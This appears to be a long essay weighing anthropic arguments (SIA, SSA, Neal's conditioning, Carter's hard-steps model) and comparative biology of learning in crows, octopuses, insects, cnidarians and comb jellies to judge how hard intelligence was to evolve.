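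If the universe is small, the existence of observers is still strong evidence against the hypothesis that intelligence is hard to evolve. Neal roughly estimates that the observable universe has 10^22 stars. If each had one planet with life and nothing lay beyond them, the chance that anyone would exist is practically 1 if intelligence is easy to evolve and about 10^-978 if it is hard. The hard hypothesis is therefore credible only if the universe contains something like 10^1000 planets. It may contain that many, because theories in which the early universe expanded extremely fast generally imply that the universe is infinite.

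A smaller universe is enough if evolving intelligence is less difficult. If intelligence evolves on one planet in 10^20, then 10^22 planets would produce about a hundred intelligent species, and our existence would not be surprising. But evolution's total computation, including the failures, would be 10^61 FLOP.

Someone who uses SSA therefore has to rely heavily on prior beliefs and on biology. In *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, Lacki (2016) proposed a prior that allows any q from 1 down to 10^(−10^122), with the weight spread evenly over ln(1 − ln q). About 97% of the weight then falls below one in 10^1000. Lacki concludes that the prior leans towards our being isolated from other intelligent species, but that we should not be confident of this. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) start from biology and reach the opposite view in *A reassessment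 of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They think that humans may have been a probable outcome.

Under SIA, prior beliefs hardly matter. Easy evolution produces 10^999 times as many planets with observers like us as hard evolution does, so the odds in its favour become 10^999 to 1. Shulman and Bostrom give a figure of 10^1000 because in their easy scenario most planets with life produce such observers. They point out that even if all the other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

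SSA can lead to much the same conclusion if the reference class is wide enough. Suppose it includes every animal on every planet with life, and that such planets have about equally many animals whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Nearly all members of the class are then worms, insects and the like, so finding oneself a human is surprising, but about 10^999 times less so if intelligence is easy to evolve. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. That works for their example of estimating what share of people are Welsh, but not here. Adding animals that would exist whether or not intelligence evolved changes our existence from no evidence on the question to nearly conclusive evidence. A supporter of SSA can reply that a worm cannot wonder how it evolved and so does not belong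 in the class, but then the answer depends on that exclusion.

### Late arrival, missing aliens and simulated observers

SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, and Shulman and Bostrom show that this limits how easy it can make evolution look. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually evolved within a few hundred million years, there would be more planets with intelligent life, but fewer on which it had arrived as late as ours. SIA therefore seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes several billion years and appears on many planets with life but not all. (The physicist Brandon Carter drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same late arrival.)

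We also see no aliens. If intelligent species were common and able to spread, one of them might have colonized the Earth before people evolved, or at least made itself visible. Whatever prevented this is called the Great Filter. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours explanations in which the filter acts late, because these leave more observers in our position. For instance, civilizations might destroy themselves, or travel between stars might be impossible.

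SIA can shift the odds by a very large factor. Suppose you think there is a 0.1% chance that there is a late filter and intelligence evolves on one planet in ten, and a 99.9% chance that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^11, or roughly one per galaxy. There would be 10^10 times as many observers like us in the late-filter case, so SIA turns odds of about a thousand to one against the late filter into about ten million to one in its favour.

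This protects the claim that intelligence evolves easily, but only by supposing that something stops intelligent species from spreading or being seen. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes the clash between the crowded universe that SIA predicts and the apparently empty sky as an SIA version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if they should be common. The paper treats the clash as tacit support for its hypothesis that a destructive "infection" reduces the number of observers, but acknowledges that other mechanisms could do the same.

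If computer simulations of brains can be conscious, the count of observers must also include simulated people. An advanced civilization might run enormous numbers of them, some with exactly our experiences. Under SIA, even a small initial credence that we are simulated can grow into near certainty, because simulated observers could vastly outnumber evolved ones. Once civilizations arise often enough to use most of the resources available for computing, easier evolution adds few observers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not so rare that most of those resources go unused.

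They add that SIA and the simulation hypothesis together directly support the feasibility of AI, since advanced AI would make very large simulated populations easier to produce. But this argument rests on SIA and on assumptions about what future civilizations would do with their computers, and the history of life on Earth adds almost nothing to it.

### Whether SIA settles too much in advance

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such strong conclusions about the world on almost a priori grounds. The standard illustration is Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher. In Neal's version, one theory implies that the universe contains about ten trillion intelligent species, another implies that it contains about ten, and the ordinary evidence favours neither. A philosopher who accepts SIA considers the first theory a trillion times more likely. Experiments could hardly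 change the philosopher's mind, because the chance that an experiment was botched or fraudulent is much greater than one in a trillion. The problem is worse for infinite universes, because if you give any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA raises that probability to 1.

Defenders of SIA can accept these consequences, and Shulman and Bostrom say the argument from evolution is well supported for anyone who does. Those who accept them usually do so because they think the alternatives are worse. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) argues that anyone who rejects SIA has to accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions.

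The doomsday argument starts from the fact that you are roughly the 60 billionth human. If there will only ever be 200 billion humans, the chance of being among the first 60 billion is 30%. If there will be 200 trillion, it is 0.03%. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), your place in the sequence therefore favours the smaller total, and so an earlier end for humanity, by 1,000 to 1. The self-indication assumption (SIA) cancels this factor exactly, because the larger total contains 1,000 times as many people. Brewer and colleagues accept the doomsday factor but point out that it is modest compared with what people usually know about populations.

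A better argument for SIA involves an outsider who has the same information as you. Barlow (2024), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, imagines someone who telephones a room chosen in advance. In God's coin toss, if the caller picks room 7 and someone answers, the caller should give heads a probability of 1/2, because room 7 is occupied whether the coin lands heads or tails. The person in room 7 now knows what the caller knows, yet should be 99% sure of heads under SSA, whereas under SIA the two agree. The caller could instead telephone a planet with life, chosen in advance. An answer is 10^999 times more likely if intelligence is easy to evolve, and the person who answers should presumably agree about that too.

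However, Barlow also proved that, unless the number of observers is fixed in advance, no rule can satisfy both this principle of agreement and two others that look just as reasonable. The first is that you should think yourself equally likely to be in any of the occupied rooms. The second is that, once we know somebody exists, the observers inside should give the coin the same odds as everyone outside. Supporters of SIA give up the second of these, and supporters of SSA give up agreement with the caller.

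Neal makes a similar point with imaginary beings that live in the atmosphere of every star, in numbers that do not depend on how planets or life evolve. If those in the Sun's atmosphere discovered people on Earth, they would take this as evidence that planets with people are common, and it is hard to see why people with the same information should disagree. Under SSA, the two groups can agree if both are in the reference class. But SSA's conclusions about planets then depend on how many star-beings there are, which seems irrelevant.

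Brewer and colleagues instead imagine running a simulation of a universe. If any beings arise in it, the program picks one at random and shows you its details. You learn what typical beings are like and that at least one exists, but not how many there are. So the dispute is largely about whether finding yourself alive is like getting an answer when you telephone a planet chosen in advance, or like being shown one example from a list of successes. Researchers usually know how a sample reached them, but nobody knows of any process that selected us, so the choice between these pictures depends on which consequences one finds less absurd.

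Part of what makes the presumptuous philosopher seem absurd may not apply to evolution. Neal distinguishes between theories that disagree about the size of the universe and theories that disagree about how densely observers occur within it. Theories about how easily intelligence evolves are of the second kind. The star-beings example supports preferring theories with a greater density of observers, but not theories with a larger universe.

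### Conditioning on everything you know

Neal thinks both rules are unnecessary. In his method, Full Non-indexical Conditioning, you condition on everything you know, but only in the form "someone with exactly these memories exists." Any particular observer has a tiny chance ε of having your memories. With n observers, the chance that at least one has them is close to nε, so a hypothesis with ten times as many observers makes the existence of someone with your memories about ten times as likely. The results nearly always match SIA's, and the method doesn't require a reference class.

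Brewer and colleagues object that the method is as presumptuous as SIA. They imagine Alice, who has spent her whole life in a prison cell. Her prior gives equal weight to each order of magnitude of the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. By Neal's method, her existence should make her 99.9% sure that this chance is above one in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues add a step in which Alice is selected from all the observers. If each of M observers has a small chance ε of being Alice, the chance that one of them is Alice is εM, and the chance that she is then selected is 1/M. The product is ε however many observers there are, so her existence rules out only a universe with no observers.

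Their calculation sets aside the evidence that matters most in Neal's own treatment, which is that no other species has interfered with us. Let p be the chance that someone with your memories arises if nobody interferes. Whatever makes this more likely also makes other intelligent species more likely, so the expected number that would have settled the Earth or made themselves known is proportional to p. Neal writes this number as fpV, where f reflects how able and willing species are to travel and communicate, and V reflects how many places and times they could have reached us from. Then:

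P(someone like you exists) = p × e^(−fpV)

For fixed f and V, this is largest when the expected number of interfering species is exactly one:

| Expected number of interfering species | Probability of your existence, relative to the maximum |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 25% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

Suppose any intelligent species that arose around one of our galaxy's 10^11 stars would have interfered with us. The best-supported frequency is then about one species per 10^11 stars. That is far rarer than one planet in ten, and assuming one planet with life per star, it would raise the estimate of evolution's total computation to about 10^52 FLOP. But it is still higher than one in 10^1000 by a factor of nearly 10^989. The absence of such interference therefore limits how easy evolution can be on Neal's method, but gives almost no help to the hard hypothesis.

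The method has less effect on beliefs about particular steps in evolution. For example, Neal gives the chance that multicellular life evolves from single cells a prior mean of 11.1%. If species could never interfere with each other, your existence would raise this to 13.7%. If interference is likely enough, it stays at 11.1%, because many other factors could explain how common intelligence is overall. But Neal's prior for this step was narrow, with 95% of the weight between 4% and 25%. Someone who gave serious weight to odds of one in 10^100 would have to revise their estimate much more.

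Neal's approach fails in an infinite universe. If the universe were about 10^(30 billion) times larger than the part we can see, someone with exactly your memories would probably exist somewhere else. In an infinite universe, such a person is certain to exist whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, so conditioning on that person's existence doesn't change the probability of either hypothesis. Neal advises ignoring infinity for now, as people do in everyday life. This advice is awkward here because the hypothesis that intelligence is hard to evolve is credible only if the universe is enormous, and theories that predict an enormous universe usually predict an infinite one.

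Researchers still disagree about what to count as evidence. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) treats the existence of living observers as part of the data to be explained, and acknowledges that its argument fails if we should take their existence as given.

### Learning and human-level intelligence

The selection effect also applies to anything else that human-level intelligence requires. Shulman and Bostrom note that it could hide extraordinary luck in the origin of life, complex cells or nervous systems, or even in the layout of the Solar System. It could also hide luck in the evolution of learning, since a being that had never learned anything could hardly ask how it evolved. Any being that can ask should therefore expect to find learners among its ancestors, even if learning evolves on only one planet in 10^1000.

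Traits that observers don't need can provide evidence of how easily they evolve. In the earlier sonar example, Shulman and Bostrom suppose that sonar exists on either all planets with observers like us or only 1% of them. Finding it on Earth favours the first hypothesis by 100 to 1, even under SSA. The same reasoning applies to learning in animals outside our ancestry. Suppose another lineage that starts without learning has either a 90% chance of evolving it or a one in a million chance. Observers will find learning in their own lineage in both cases, but finding it in the other lineage favours the higher chance by 900,000 to 1. This is why people who argue from evolution pay so much attention to octopuses and crows.

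Learning in another lineage counts in full as evidence only if that lineage started without it. Sea slugs and fruit flies both use cyclic AMP when they learn, and they may have inherited this from an ancestor shared with us. If so, their learning and ours go back to one event in our own ancestry, and the selection effect applies to that event no matter how many kinds of animals now benefit from it.

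Laboratory experiments avoid the problem because our existence did not guarantee their results. We would still exist if Mery and Kawecki's flies had not become better at learning after 51 generations, so their improvement is ordinary evidence, though only about improving animals that could already learn. No one has run such an experiment for human-level intelligence.

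## Independent origins of learning and complex brains

Octopuses and crows are good evidence of how easily learning evolves only to the extent that they did not inherit their abilities from an ancestor shared with us. Biologists call the independent origin of a similar trait in separate lineages convergent evolution.

### Why convergence escapes the selection effect

If Shulman and Bostrom's two hypotheses about sonar (all planets with observers like us have it, or only 1% do) start out equally likely, finding it on Earth gives:

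P(all planets | sonar on Earth) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

For something that observers need, such as a nervous system, the 1/100 becomes 1 under SSA, and the probability stays at 1/2.

Additional origins make the evidence stronger. Suppose an ability arises an average of λ times per planet outside the observers' own ancestry. If these origins are independent, the chance of finding exactly two is λ²e^(−λ)/2. That is about 27% if λ is 2, but only 0.005% if λ is 0.01, so finding two favours the higher rate by about 5,500 to 1. Finding just one would favour it by about 27 to 1.

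These calculations are about planets, and a trait found on most planets can still be rare among lineages. If a planet has a million lineages, each with a one in 100,000 chance of evolving large brains, it will almost certainly have some large-brained animals, although most of its lineages will have none. Octopuses have large brains, for example, but clams, which are also molluscs, have no heads. The frequency per planet is what matters for estimates like Cotra's, because their totals already include every lineage on Earth.

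The main difficulty is establishing that the origins were independent. That depends on when the last common ancestor lived and what it could already do.

| Animals compared with humans | Last common ancestor | What it probably had | What may have evolved separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | A small mammal's brain | A very large brain |
| Crows | About 300 million years ago | A simple vertebrate brain | Toolmaking and the circuits behind it |
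| Octopuses and insects | At least 560 million years ago | A very simple nervous system | Large brains and centres for memory |
| Sea anemones and jellyfish | Earlier still | A net of neurons | Associative learning |
| Comb jellies | About 700 million years ago | Possibly no neurons | Neurons |

### Crows and the bird brain

A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves to hunt insects, and some deceive other birds to protect their hidden food. In 2016, Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild crows of Betty's species often bend twigs when making tools, so she may have been adapting an existing habit instead of inventing a new one.

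A century ago, the appearance of bird brains led anatomists to doubt that birds could learn much and to think that much of their behaviour was reflexive. In mammals, the neocortex has neat layers of neurons. It is part of the pallium, the brain region responsible for most memory and thinking. Most of a bird's pallium has no such layers, and the neurobiologist Fernando García-Moreno describes its structures as "unspecified balls of neurons" in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence evolved at least twice in vertebrate animals* (2025).

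In the 1960s the neuroscientist Harvey Karten began tracing connections in bird brains and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuits from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later objected that the matching circuits grow from different parts of the embryo's brain, which suggests that they evolved separately.

Three papers published in *Science* in February 2025 addressed this dispute with newer methods. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025) compared when neurons form in the embryo and which genes they use in chicks, geckos and mammals. Neurons in similar sensory circuits formed at different times and in different places, which supports separate origins.

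In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, a team from Heidelberg reported more mixed results. Excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, were similar across species in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Elsewhere in the pallium they had mostly diverged, although some in birds still resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Ikerbasque, the Basque science foundation, said in a statement on both papers that inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, have changed much less over hundreds of millions of years.

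The third paper, listed in the blog post *Mammals and birds took different paths* (2025), compared enhancers, stretches of DNA that help switch genes on, and emphasised similarities between bird and mammal neurons. The three results are compatible if birds and mammals evolved separate circuits partly from old cell types.

Crows are therefore good evidence that evolution can get from a simple vertebrate brain to a toolmaker's brain without extraordinary luck. We can learn much less from them about how hard it was to evolve that simple brain, which already had dopamine neurons and probably much of the machinery for learning from reward. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that compares elephants' tool use and sense of number with those of great apes, but elephants are evidence about a still shorter part of evolution, because they inherited a neocortex from the same ancestor as we did.

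### Octopuses and insects

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that also gave rise to earthworms and nematodes. Octopuses have about 500 million neurons, most of them in the arms, and more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. They can remember, communicate by sight and use tools. In Indonesia, biologists have filmed octopuses carrying coconut shell halves across the sea floor and later hiding inside them.

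In the 1950s Brian Boycott and J. Z. Young investigated where octopuses store what they learn. Intact octopuses soon learned to leave a crab alone when a white square beside it signalled an electric shock. After the experimenters removed the vertical lobe of the brain, the animals mostly kept attacking. In 2003 Binyamin Hochner and colleagues found that synapses in this lobe grow stronger after intense activity, much as they do in the mammalian hippocampus. But this strengthening does not require the NMDA receptor, a molecule that usually triggers it in the hippocampus. The difference is some of the best evidence that a similar form of plasticity evolved independently in octopuses and mammals.

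Insects descend from the same wormlike ancestor. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, yet bees can learn tasks unlike any they face in nature. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues trained bumblebees to roll a small ball to a target for sugar. Bees that had watched a trained bee learned faster, and often chose a ball closer to the target than the one they had seen it use.

Much of an insect's learning takes place in the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures in the brain. In a fruit fly, each contains about 2,000 small neurons, and each odour activates only a few per cent of them. Dopamine then changes the connections from the active neurons to a much smaller set of output neurons, which influence whether the fly approaches or avoids the odour. The octopus's vertical lobe also spreads signals over very many small neurons and passes the results to far fewer. This arrangement makes different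 experiences easier to tell apart, which may be why it appears in both insects and octopuses.

Biologists disagree about whether insects' mushroom bodies evolved independently. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* reports a view that they and a neighbouring region share ancestry with the vertebrate hippocampus and basal ganglia. It describes the octopus's memory structures only as analogous to the hippocampus, meaning that they do a similar job. If the view about insects is right, they inherited at least the basic plan of their memory centres from an ancestor they share with us, and the selection effect could hide how unlikely that plan was to evolve.

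A recent finding slightly favours separate origins. *The three-banded panther worm rewrites brain evolution* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the worm has a unique brain structure, which hints that nervous systems became centralised before they divided into regions. The common ancestor of insects and vertebrates might then have had a simple brain without a specialised memory centre. But one worm is weak evidence about an animal that lived more than 500 million years ago, especially since biologists still dispute where the worm's group belongs on the tree of life.

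### Open-ended learning in the Cambrian

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study the evolution of learning and consciousness, distinguish simple conditioning from what they call unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of features, such as a shape, colour and smell that together predict food. It can also learn new sequences of actions and build on what it has already learned. For example, after learning that a light predicts food, it can learn that a tone predicts the light.

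Ginsburg and Jablonka find this ability in most vertebrates, some arthropods (the group that includes insects and crabs) and cephalopods such as octopuses. They think it first arose in early vertebrates and arthropods around the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, and in cephalopods much later. They also suggest that learning helped drive the rapid appearance of new kinds of animals in the Cambrian, because animals that learned posed new problems for their predators and prey.

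If this history is right, open-ended learning evolved at least three times, twice outside our lineage. That would be strong evidence that open-ended learning is not very hard to evolve from a simple nervous system. But fossils do not show what an animal could learn, so the dates depend on comparing living animals and assuming that their common ancestors had the abilities they share. The list may also be incomplete. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* suggests that some land snails might qualify, since they show blocking and can learn from a cue that only predicts another cue.

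Origins close together in time may also have had a common cause. More oxygen, larger bodies or the spread of predators could have made learning worthwhile in several lineages at once. A common cause would not matter much to a programmer who could supply similar conditions, but it would make the Cambrian origins weaker evidence about planets where those conditions never arise.

### Learning without a central brain

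Until recently, most evidence suggested that associative learning began in early bilaterians, the group with left and right sides that includes worms, insects and vertebrates. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, a 2021 review, adopted this view and noted that nearly all attempts to find such learning in cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish and sea anemones, had failed. Cnidarians have neurons but no central brain, and their lineage split from ours before the bilaterians diversified.

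Two 2023 studies challenged this. In *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023) trained small sea anemones to associate light with a mild electric shock. The shock makes an anemone pull in its mouth and tentacles. The animals received light and shock together 20 times in 50 minutes, and ten minutes later the experimenters tested them with light alone.

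| Training (36 animals in each group) | Share that retracted in response to light |
|---|---|
| Light and shock together | 72% |
| Light and shock at different times | 30% |
| Light only | 11% |
| Shock only | 8% |

If the shocks had only made the anemones jumpy, the animals would have retracted just as often when the light and shock came separately. A computer analysis of more animals, which counted only clear contractions, found a smaller difference, 49% against 24%.

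Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* describes the other study, which tested Caribbean box jellyfish. They live among mangrove roots and judge a root's distance by how dark it looks against the water. Jan Bielecki and colleagues put 12 of them in a tank whose wall had pale grey stripes that looked like distant roots. The jellyfish bumped into the wall 1.8 times a minute at first, but by the end of a session of about seven minutes they bumped into it only 0.78 times a minute and kept further away.

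The researchers then removed some of the animals' rhopalia, small stalks that each hold six eyes and about 1,000 neurons. They showed each rhopalium pale bars while giving it weak electric pulses that imitated a collision. The rhopalia began to respond to bars they had ignored before, with signals like those a jellyfish produces when it swims away from an obstacle. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs was cautious about the study because it used few animals and their performance varied. The rhopalia experiment makes it harder to attribute the change to chance swimming, but it also needs repeating.

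These results show that learning is either older than central brains or evolved more than once. Botton-Amiot thinks the common ancestor of cnidarians may have been able to learn, while the evolutionary biologist Nagayasu Nakanishi suggests learning may have evolved several times. The way to tell is to compare mechanisms. If anemones use cyclic AMP the same way slugs and flies do, a common origin becomes more likely. Botton-Amiot and colleagues say the role of cyclic AMP in cnidarians is still unknown, and researchers dispute whether serotonin and dopamine serve as signals in these animals.

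Even if learning had a single ancient origin, the jellyfish still shows that about a thousand neurons can be enough for associative learning. This suggests that the first learning circuit was fairly small, although it does not show how easily selection could find it.

Learning may even be older than neurons. *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system* says there is ample evidence of both habituation and associative learning in organisms without neurons, including bacteria, fungi and plants. This is too confident, at least about associative learning. Botton-Amiot and colleagues describe associative learning in single cells as debated, and in 2020 Kasey Markel failed to reproduce a well-known experiment in which pea plants seemed to learn that a breeze predicted light.

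### Whether comb jellies evolved neurons separately

Shulman and Bostrom wrote that nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so neurons could have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. Research on comb jellies, a group of marine predators, has made a single origin much less certain. Comb jellies have nerves and muscles, but sponges have neither. The comb jelly lineage split from that of other animals around 700 million years ago, according to Quanta Magazine's *Ctenophores Aren’t Just Beautiful. They’re Biological Wonders* (2026).

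If sponges branched off from the other animals first, neurons could easily have evolved once, after that split. If comb jellies branched off first, either neurons evolved twice or the first animals had neurons and sponges lost them. In the latter case, placozoans, which are tiny flat animals without neurons, must have lost them too.

In 2008 Casey Dunn and colleagues compared genes from 77 organisms and unexpectedly found that comb jellies had branched off from other animals first. Later studies have disagreed. In *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* (2023), Darrin Schultz and colleagues compared how genes are arranged on chromosomes. Some groups of genes sit on separate chromosomes in comb jellies and in the single-celled relatives of animals, but together in sponges and other animals. Since merged groups are very hard to separate again, the pattern suggests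 that comb jellies split off before the groups merged. Richard Copley questioned whether the pattern is statistically significant in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, but Schultz stands by the result.

In November 2025, Steenwyk and King's *Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree* cautiously favored sponges over comb jellies as the first branch. In its main dataset, 82 genes consistently supported sponges and only six supported comb jellies. Dunn, Zhou and colleagues, in *Response to Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root*, found that 45 of the 82 genes could not help decide between the two because they lacked data from comb jellies or from the non-animals needed for comparison. After they corrected this and other errors, 370 genes supported comb jellies and 174 supported sponges. In January 2026, Scientific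 American's *What were the first animals?* reported that Steenwyk and King had acknowledged mistakes and said they would retract the paper.

The evidence now seems to favour comb jellies as the first branch, though the debate shows no sign of ending, according to *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*, a 2026 review. Even a settled family tree would not show whether neurons evolved twice or disappeared from sponges. Anatomy provides some additional evidence. In *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023) reconstructed five neurons from a young comb jelly's nerve net and found that one continuous membrane enclosed them all. In most other animals, neurons are separate cells that communicate across synapses. Moroz (2023), in *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling*, adds that comb jellies appear to lack the small transmitter molecules common in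 other nervous systems.

However, comb jellies do have synapses between some other cells, and their nerve net has ion channels similar to those in other animals' neurons. The nerve net may be a heavily modified version of something inherited. Burkhardt and colleagues call it a mosaic of newly evolved parts and altered old ones, which are hard to tell apart. By contrast, *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* says that the neurons of cnidarians and bilaterians are almost certainly homologous, meaning inherited from a common ancestor.

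A second origin of neurons would rule out the possibility that they are astronomically hard to evolve from early animal cells. It would be a second origin of learning only if comb jellies also learn, which few researchers have tested. Engineers already have artificial neurons, so the difficulty of evolving real ones matters less to them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that simulated neurons predict the behaviour of real ones quite well but might still lack some subtle feature that intelligence requires.

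### Shared machinery and shared accidents

Eyes show how shared ancestry can make convergence look more impressive than it is. People, octopuses and fruit flies all detect light with proteins called opsins, and similar genes, including *PAX6*, help control how their eyes develop. Their common ancestor already had both, although their eyes now differ greatly and biologists often cite them as independent inventions. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some obscure genetic or cellular mechanism could have played the same role for intelligence. If that mechanism arose by extraordinary luck, octopuses and people would both have benefited from it, and counting them as two independent successes would understate the luck involved.

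The Earth could also be unusually favourable, for example in its geology or its position in the Solar System. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such conditions would cause AI designers much difficulty, and think it somewhat more plausible that there is a serious hidden problem in designing neurons. That seems right, since designers don't have to reproduce the Earth's geology, but they could fail by overlooking an essential component of neurons.

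Crows, elephants and people may also have benefited from the same accident, the asteroid impact that killed all the dinosaurs except birds 66 million years ago. By some older fossil estimates, the largest brains relative to body size hardly grew during the age of the dinosaurs, then grew rapidly after the impact. If the dinosaurs had been preventing more intelligent animals from evolving, the impact had to be large enough to remove them but small enough to spare our ancestors. Crows and elephants would then be poor evidence about planets without such an impact, because their intelligence would have depended on it as much as ours did.

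The fossil evidence for this is mixed. In 2022 Ornella Bertrand and colleagues found that mammals' brains initially shrank relative to their bodies after the impact, because their bodies grew faster. Relative brain size began to rise substantially only about ten million years later, which suggests that competition among mammals mattered as well as the absence of dinosaurs. The objection also applies less clearly to octopuses and insects. Bees, for instance, had existed for tens of millions of years when the asteroid struck.

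Even if the objection is correct, the luck involved is modest. Impacts of that size probably happen every few hundred million years, so most planets like Earth would have several chances. Needing an impact might make intelligence ten or a hundred times rarer, but that factor is tiny compared with the odds of one in 10^1000 in Shulman and Bostrom's pessimistic scenario. A programmer running an artificial world could also remove a dominant species.

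### From clever animals to people

None of these animals is close to human-level intelligence. Their learning algorithms may gain little from more neurons, or the algorithms may be good but the animals' circumstances may not make larger brains worthwhile. Their behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right. Most octopuses live only a year or two and never meet their parents, so even an excellent learner has little time to use what it learns and no family to learn from. Crows have to fly, which makes a heavy brain a disadvantage, but ravens still have more than a billion neurons in the pallium, about as many as a capuchin monkey has in its cortex.

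Only one species has human-level intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to doubt that this shows the last steps toward it were hard. Humans have driven many species extinct, occupy the niche of dominant tool-user and have outlasted all other hominids. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from following, most civilizations will find themselves without equals, even if such intelligence evolves easily.

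The absence of a second human-level species is even less informative because ours is so recent. Suppose that, once animals like crows and apes exist, a new human-level species appears every ten million years on average. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so the chance of another appearing in that time is only about 3%, even without human interference. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, but they don't count as an independent case because they inherited most of that size from an ancestor they shared with us.

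## What the timing of evolution on Earth implies

Octopuses and crows are evidence about what evolution could do once simple nervous systems existed. Life is several times older than nervous systems, and some steps on the way to humans seem to have happened only once, so there is no second lineage to compare. The dates of these steps are still informative, because a history that depended on great luck tends to follow a particular pattern in time.

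### Carter's argument

In 1983 Brandon Carter noticed a coincidence. People appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and astronomers expected the Sun to burn steadily for about ten billion years in all. The first figure depends on mutation and selection, and the second on how fast a star uses up its hydrogen. The two differ by a factor of about two, though they could easily have differed by a factor of a million.

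Carter asked how long intelligence would take to evolve, on average, on a planet like the Earth that stayed habitable forever. Nobody could calculate this, so he allowed for a huge range of answers. If the average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. An average close to the Sun's lifetime would fit the time we took to evolve, but only a tiny part of the range lies there. If the average were much longer, intelligence would never evolve on most planets, and on the few where it did, it would often appear late in the period before the star made the planet uninhabitable. Carter thought this last case was the most likely, and concluded that intelligent life is rare.

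The argument treats us as if we were drawn at random from all evolved observers, as the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) recommends. It also assigns much of the prior probability to very long average times for evolution, and assumes that nothing delayed evolution on Earth. Later critics have focused on these last two assumptions.

### How hard steps spread out

Carter's model divides the path to intelligence into steps. A hard step is a necessary evolutionary change whose expected waiting time exceeds the planet's habitable period. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) compares a hard step to rolling two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

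Suppose a hard step has a small, constant chance λ of happening each year. Over t years the chance that it happens is about λt. If a second step can start only after the first, the chance that both happen by time t is about λ₁λ₂t²/2. The 2 is there because half of all pairs of dates would put the steps in the wrong order. For n steps:

P(all n steps by time t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ · tⁿ / n!

Now consider only the planets that finish all n steps within the habitable period T. The share of them that had finished by time t is:

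P(finished by t, given finished by T) = (t/T)ⁿ

The λs have cancelled, so the dates of the steps on a successful planet don't depend on how difficult the steps are. They behave like n dates picked at random from the habitable period and put in order. They divide the period into n + 1 intervals, counting the time left at the end, and each interval averages T/(n + 1). The chance that a given interval is shorter than s is 1 − (1 − s/T)ⁿ.

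The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this in 1998 with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, and we hear only about people who open all five locks.

| Lock | Average time with no deadline (hours) | Average time among successes (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
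| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

The two easy locks take about their usual time, but the hardest two take as long as each other, although one is ten times harder. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an expected time of a million years would look much the same. The dates of evolutionary steps can therefore suggest how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

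Life's early start on Earth is also only weak evidence that life begins easily. A popular argument, made by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis in 2002, holds that the faster life arose on Earth, the more probable it is elsewhere. But if the origin of life was the first of five hard steps in 5.6 billion years, it would still come within the first 300 million years on about 24% of the planets that complete all five.

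### How many hard steps fit

If the Earth has used 4.5 billion years of a habitable period of 5.6 billion, the formula gives these results:

| Number of hard steps | Average interval (billion years) | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.93 | 34% |
| 7 | 0.70 | 22% |
| 13 | 0.40 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.06 | 3 in 10 billion |

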